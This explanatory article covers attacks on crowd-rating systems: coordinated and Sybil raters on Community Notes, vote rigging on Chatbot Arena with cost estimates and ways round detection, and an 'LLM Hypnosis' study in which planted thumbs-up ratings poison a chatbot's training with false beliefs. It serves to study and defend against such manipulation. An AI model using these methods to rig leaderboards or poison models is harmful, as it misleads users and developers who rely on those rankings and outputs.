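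Coordinated bad raters voted down only helpful notes with a particular slant, as partisans might do to protect their own side's posts. Suppressing all the targeted notes took about 20% of raters, perhaps because each misrated fewer notes. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes with the opposite slant were almost unaffected. A platform that checked only the overall quality of its published notes could miss much of the damage.

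The number of bad raters needed also depended on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes, and between 7% and 20% to reach 90% pollution. The algorithm was easier to disrupt when honest raters were polarised, and also when they preferred to rate notes from one side, whether their own or the other.

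Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the algorithm. Simulated raters vote according to the algorithm's formula and their disagreements fit on one scale, neither of which is true of real raters. Other assumptions favour the saboteurs, who know which notes are truly helpful and make up 5% of raters, a large share on a big platform. The dataset behind the simulation contains about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people or accounts. But a campaign against a single note needs only enough of the people who rate that note.

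### Manufactured agreement

Getting a bad note displayed looks harder than hiding a good one, since the attacker needs support from raters on both sides. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, November 2024), X's team called the algorithm "naturally manipulation resistant", even though its code is public. They argued that raters have a reason to vote sincerely because their ratings decide which notes appear. This holds for people who care about every note they rate, but an account that exists to promote one note can use all its other ratings to prepare for that one.

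Community Notes estimates a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so one actor can run Sybil accounts whose rating histories make them look like people with opposing politics. When these accounts all support a note, the algorithm counts their agreement as agreement across real political groups. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X, studied this weakness in 2026 entirely in simulation, using real ratings from X up to January 2025. The estimated viewpoints of their 100 simulated accounts were spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

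They then calculated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to pass the threshold. The table shows the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten. The simulated accounts didn't reach the wider range of viewpoints found among real raters.

| Note's original score | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated unhelpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
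| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (not displayed) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study found that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could pass with fewer than ten ratings, or 7.0% for viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached. So small a group could not push through notes that most people dislike. Many of the notes it could push through were already near the threshold, and some of those probably deserved to appear. A few hostile ratings could also push many displayed notes below the threshold.

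The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, because it tilts the fitted line so that the line is higher at viewpoint zero. Selvam and colleagues call this property undesirable. Because of it, counting a group's helpful votes may not reveal everything the group is doing.

To compare defences, they modelled the cost of manipulating one note:

$$C=c_m+n_v\,n_a\,c_a+n_v\,c_v$$

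Here $c_m$ is the cost of modelling how the algorithm will score notes, which is close to zero because X publishes its code and ratings. The attacker needs $n_v$ ratings, each costing $c_v$ to cast, and must maintain $n_a$ accounts per usable rating, each costing $c_a$. If the attacker needs ten ratings and one account per rating, and pays $3 a month for each account's phone number and five cents of labour per rating, the total for one month is $30.50.

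The real cost is probably higher, at least for a first attempt, because the formula leaves out the labour of building rating histories. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts at five cents per rating. An attacker could reuse the accounts to spread that cost over several targets, but reuse also makes them easier to detect.

### Reputation rules

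X's team has always expected attacks. Birdwatch's *Challenges*, an early guide to the programme, calls coordinated manipulation "a crucial risk for open rating systems". The full system has defences that the core formula lacks, so neither study shows exactly how many votes an attacker would need on X today.

Some of these defences depend on reputation. According to Twitter's 2022 post *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, new contributors start with a rating score of zero and must reach five before they can write notes. They earn points by correctly identifying which notes others will find helpful or unhelpful. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, a rating generally counts towards reputation only if made before the note received its first verdict, which stops people from earning points by copying a known result. But later ratings still affect the note,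 so a crowd that arrives from Telegram can influence it.

The system also removes raters whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time, and Truong and colleagues included this filter in their simulation. It removed nearly all uncoordinated saboteurs while they were a small but noticeable minority. It failed when they reached about 12% of raters, because they had shifted the verdicts it used to judge them. Against coordinated groups, most of the raters it removed were honest. A reputation filter is therefore a weak defense against the attacks in this study, because it depends on the scores they distort.

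*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a finer measure. In X's core model, all raters who pass the filter have equal influence on a note's score after the model adjusts for their viewpoints. A new rater also looks politically neutral until the model has seen enough of their ratings, and votes from apparently neutral raters matter most. The paper replaces $i_n$ in the formula with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ measures how closely a rater's votes follow the note's quality after the model has removed the effect of viewpoint. Someone who always votes with their party gets a low $\rho_u$ and little influence. Weighting raters by consistency alone would instead give partisans more influence, since their votes are very predictable.

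They tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. It also substantially reduced the damage when they added coordinated attacks on notes from the opposing side. However, $\rho_u$ measures agreement with quality estimates that come from the ratings themselves. Accounts that rate sensibly for months before lying about one note could earn a high weight, as the false workers did under CRH on crowdsourcing platforms.

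### X's other safeguards

Selvam and colleagues discuss how three further safeguards would affect manufactured agreement:

- Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. X can drop their ratings or check how much the score changes without them. This is the closest match to the attack, and it works better the more often a group reuses its accounts.
- A second check recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also becomes more useful when attackers reuse accounts, because heavy use moves them into the excluded group.
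- A displayed note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. Accounts that already imitate both sides meet this requirement with little extra effort.

The first two make a long campaign harder to sustain, but a group that targets one important note and then disappears leaves less evidence. In politics, correlated ratings are also an ambiguous sign of coordination, because honest partisans often rate the same notes in the same way. A strict detector would therefore remove some of the disagreement that a bridging algorithm needs.

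Attackers also have to keep a bad note displayed once it appears. A displayed note attracts more ratings, which can push it back below the threshold before X locks its status after two weeks. Both X's team and Truong and colleagues leave this feedback out of their calculations. The extra ratings protect popular posts more than obscure ones, and readers may already have seen the bad note by the time it is taken down.

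X added a defence in response to Selvam and colleagues' work. The attack depends on contributors choosing which notes they rate, so X recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. Contributors can still rate freely, so honest ones lose little. Steinhardt and colleagues' crowdsourcing method assigns answers to raters at random for a similar reason.

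Under the cost model, if X asks a random 1% of contributors to rate a note, an attacker needs about 100 accounts for each one that is asked. Ten usable ratings would then take 1,000 accounts and cost about $3,000 instead of $30. This estimate assumes that X chooses contributors independently of anything the attacker can influence, and it comes from the model rather than from a test on attacked notes. A government or a large company may still be able to afford $3,000.

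The filter can stop a bad note from appearing, but it can't help a good note that saboteurs have already voted down. X gives displayed notes a little protection by sometimes removing them only when their score falls to 0.39 instead of 0.40, but this would barely hinder a determined group. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side. This requires an independent way to tell which side a note favours, because bad raters also distort the algorithm's estimates of slant.

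Other platforms may not have the same defences. According to its *Community Notes* page, Meta requires contributors to be adults with an account that is in good standing, is more than six months old, and has either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta also admits applicants gradually and at random, which makes it harder to enrol a large group for a particular campaign. It told the Oversight Board that it monitors contributors' behaviour and has found no coordinated manipulation so far. This is weak evidence of safety, because successfully manufactured agreement would look much like genuine agreement.

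The Oversight Board cited Truong and colleagues' finding and was not convinced that Meta's safeguards match the scale of the threat, particularly as AI agents make it easier to run many accounts. It recommended that Meta leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the programme until its data show that the safeguards work.

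## Manipulated votes on Chatbot Arena and in chatbot feedback

X's algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint before it scores a note. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, has no such step. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it without showing their names, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. Anyone can take part, including people with a model to promote. A high rank is good publicity, and some people bet on the results. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a betting market with about $95,000 in total volume, pays out according to the scores on the site.

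The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside chatbots have a similar weakness, with the difference that those votes may go into training.

### From votes to ranks

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fits the Bradley–Terry model to its votes, with one score per chatbot instead of one per answer. It chooses the scores that best reproduce all the votes and ranks the chatbots by score. A 100-point lead means that a chatbot beats its opponent 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the chatbots' names appear are counted.

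Because all the models' scores are fitted together, a vote can change the score of a model that wasn't in the match. If B beats C, B's score rises, and the scores of models with a good record against B rise a little too.

Collecting more votes makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove the bias from manipulated votes. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but 2% of the votes comparing them come from a group that always votes for A. A's expected share is then 51%, which translates to a lead of about 7 rating points. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on A's share is about 3 percentage points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 votes, the margin is about 0.3 percentage points, and the false lead looks certain.

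Arena publishes each model's rank with a "rank spread", the range of positions the model could hold given the confidence intervals. These intervals measure how much the scores might change with a fresh sample of votes from the same voters. If 2% of the votes come from people working for A, a fresh sample would include votes from those people too. Like a DRO set, the interval is centred on the data as collected.

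Extra honest votes do dilute a campaign that has stopped. Twenty planted votes make up 2% of 1,000 votes but only 0.02% of 100,000.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

Two studies from January 2025 estimated the cost of an attack. Both used copies of past voting records, so the real ranking stayed untouched.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, took about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, kept 90% as the historical record, added planted votes and recalculated the ranking. Hundreds of planted votes were enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000, the promoted models rose about ten places on average if the attacker voted strategically in every match, and about four if the attacker voted strategically only in matches that included the promoted model. These averages assume that the attacker always knows which models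 are answering.

Adding 100,000 honest votes alongside the manipulated ones reduced the gain in rank by only about one place. The record already held about 1.5 million votes, so the new ones diluted the attack by just a few percent.

A harder test used 25 models and about 23,000 votes, and the attacker had to guess the models' names. Models still rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the past votes, and by three with only the public scores. Releasing voting data lets outsiders audit the ranking, but it also helps people who want to manipulate it.

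The second study, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025), involved the site's team and 1.67 million votes. The simulated attacker recognises the promoted model 95% of the time, votes when that model seems to be in the match and otherwise abstains. The table shows some of the results.

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Planted votes | Matches the attacker had to start |
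|---|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |

The last two columns differ so much because any one model appears in only about one match in 65. The studies also count votes differently. Min and colleagues' "hundreds of votes" include every match the attacker voted in, whereas the attacker needed 24,000 matches to cast the 381 votes in the table.

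Huang and colleagues conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. This holds for six of the eight one-place moves they list among the top five. The other two, between third and fourth place, took 1,236 votes in one direction and 3,125 in the other.

### Why sparse entries are cheaper to move

If a model has $W$ wins and $L$ losses against an opponent, the Bradley–Terry model estimates its lead as $\ln(W/L)$. One extra win raises this estimate by about $1/W$. On Arena's scale, that is 0.35 points for a model with 500 wins and 0.007 points for one with 25,000. Models near the bottom also win less often, so each planted win moves them more.

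This helps explain the difference between 381 votes and 3,127. The fifth-placed model already had about 20 times as many votes as the one in last place, and lifting it four places took about eight times as many new votes. The two ratios differ because the gaps between neighbouring scores also matter.

New models also have few votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, though most models have more. A new model's rank may therefore be easiest to change just after launch, when it attracts the most attention. Arena may also show new models more often, which gives an attacker more chances to vote on them but also brings in honest votes faster.

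### What each defence costs

Huang and colleagues add up the cost of an attack in much the same way as the Community Notes researchers did:

$$\text{cost}=c_d+\Big\lceil\frac{N}{m}\Big\rceil\,c_a+N\,c_v$$

Here $c_d$ is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the promoted model, at most $440 in the experiments. $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number each account may take, $c_a$ is the price of an account and $c_v$ is the price of an action. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is about $440. Arena had some defences at the time, including bot detection and rate limits, and its operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

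Requiring voters to log in with a verified email address or phone number raises $c_a$. Most honest voters already have both, so they don't need to get new ones. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. For example, someone might stop asking about an embarrassing illness. This defence against strategic voters can therefore cause a natural preference shift among honest voters.

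**Rate limits** lower $m$, but they work only if extra accounts cost something. Suppose each account may start 50 matches a day and costs $3 a month, the price of a phone number in the Community Notes example. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first within 30 days would take 138 accounts and add $414 to the cost of the attack. Lifting the last-placed model four places would take 16 accounts and add $48. This limit would hardly affect honest voters, who averaged about 3.5 votes each in the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues also mention setting the limit at the median user's activity, which would stop far more planted votes but could restrict up to half of the honest users.

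A CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be hard for software, makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because attackers can pay services to solve the puzzles. At an assumed tenth of a cent each, 206,000 puzzles would cost $206. CAPTCHAs also take up honest voters' time. If a puzzle takes five seconds, solving one for each of the 1.67 million votes in the dataset would have taken about 2,300 hours.

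**Ignoring repeated questions** seems to make an attack much more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that learning to recognise a model's answers to each new question costs about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 matches. But Min and colleagues found that a recognition program could still identify models well enough on questions it hadn't seen in training, so the true cost may be far lower. The rule also discards honest votes on questions that many people ask.

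**Detection of unusual voting.** Huang and colleagues tested a check that compares each user's votes with the usual pattern and flags records that an honest user would produce less than 1% of the time. It therefore also flags about 1% of honest users, which would be nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 people in the dataset. The check caught attackers who voted at random in matches that didn't matter to them, but not those who followed the public ranking in those matches. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposes the second group too, because they copy its errors, but it also misinforms honest readers.

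Min and colleagues got similar results. When the attacker disguised about a fifth of the votes as ordinary ones, the detection rate fell to 20% and the promoted model kept more than 85% of its gain. A simpler rule, which suspended users who kept giving the same response, removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack, but it doesn't affect attackers who vary their votes. Checks of this kind reveal little about an account that votes only three or four times, so they push attackers to spread their votes over many accounts.

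Min and colleagues therefore also tried filtering individual votes rather than voters. Their filter discards a vote for a model if past results put its opponent's chance of winning above a threshold. With the threshold at 70%, attackers still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at 90%. The 70% threshold would also distort honest data. If A normally beats B in 75% of matches, the filter removes every honest vote for B and leaves A with a perfect record. DORO had the same flaw when it discarded the honest students who preferred the less popular answer.

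### What Arena has changed since

LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed Sybil attacks as a concern and promised statistical checks and optional logins. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site strengthened two filters in July 2025. One limits how many votes count for the most frequently repeated questions, which removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%.

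In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It described these users as voting arbitrarily, which fits careless clicking better than a campaign to manipulate the rankings. In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Before then, members of the site's online community could vote on one another's videos. Arena's changelog gives the share of votes that some filters remove, but not how many of those votes were cast to manipulate the rankings.

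Other changes correct for imbalances that don't come from manipulation. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to matches between models that meet often, to keep common pairings from dominating the scores. This may also give a planted vote on a rare pairing more influence. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into matches. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation, so it added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. This works because Arena records which answer was on the left, but it has no comparable label for paid votes.

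Agent Arena, a separate ranking that opened in June 2026, is based partly on what users do, such as whether they download the files a model produces or ask it to try again. An attacker would probably have to fake whole work sessions to influence it, which takes more effort than clicking on an answer.

The main ranking is still very open. In its FAQ, Arena invites people to submit as many votes as they like and doesn't list an account among the conditions for voting, although it offers free accounts. Better vote controls can't stop a company from testing several private versions of a model and publishing only the best score, a problem that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines.

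### One user's thumbs-up

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could only ask a chatbot questions and rate its answers. They found that one such user can change the model for everyone if the developer trains on the ratings without safeguards.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 10% of these, and the rest came from UltraFeedback to represent the ratings of honest users. The researchers then gave the model questions with one true and one false option and counted how often it assigned the false option a higher probability.

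For claims about invented things, such as an animal that doesn't exist, this happened 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time after it, depending on the version of the attack. An attacker who could write training records directly reached 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed around 60%.

The test with false financial headlines better showed how much honest ratings help. Adding 1,000 planted ratings to 2,000 honest ones raised the attack's success rate from 27% to 85%. Adding 1,000 to 10,000 honest ones raised it from 32% to 73%. The planted share was 9% instead of a third, but the final success rate was only 12 points lower. The honest ratings were about other subjects, so they did little to contradict the headlines.

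DRO would probably be a poor defence here, since it tends to give planted ratings extra weight.

The experiment doesn't show how easily someone could alter a commercial chatbot. It used one small model, and the attacker contributed hundreds of ratings to a small dataset. The model had already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from the simulated honest ratings. Choosing between two options is also a weaker test than a free conversation, in which the model would have to bring up the false claim itself. But the effect doesn't depend on one training method. The original experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the version of *LLM Hypnosis* presented at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports that the effect also persists under DPO.

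### Limiting what one user can change

The simplest safeguard is to cap how many ratings training uses from each person. In the experiment with 2,000 ratings, a cap of five would reduce the attacker's contribution from 200 ratings to 5, or about 0.3% of the total if most honest users stay below the cap. An attacker with 40 accounts could still supply all 200, so the cap depends on identity checks that stop one person from using many accounts. It also discards some ratings from honest people who rate a lot, and these may be the users who know the product best.

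An overall cap doesn't protect subjects that hardly anyone rates. Five ratings are a tiny share of the dataset, but they may be the only ratings on a little-known supplement. A developer could ignore ratings on a subject until, say, 20 different people have rated answers about it. Patients with rare diseases would then have less influence on the answers they receive, even though the original training data may have served them worst.

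Developers can also review ratings before training on them. Random spot checks work well when false ratings are common. If 10% are planted, a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. But if 250 are planted among a million, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance. Reviewers would do better to group the ratings by subject and account first, since 250 ratings in favour of the same unusual claim would then stand out. They could also compare the old and new models' answers on subjects that appear in the feedback, because scores on a general test may not change.

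Review works best for claims that someone can check, such as the planted headline that unemployment had jumped to 10.4%. It helps less with matters of taste, where an odd rating may be sincere.
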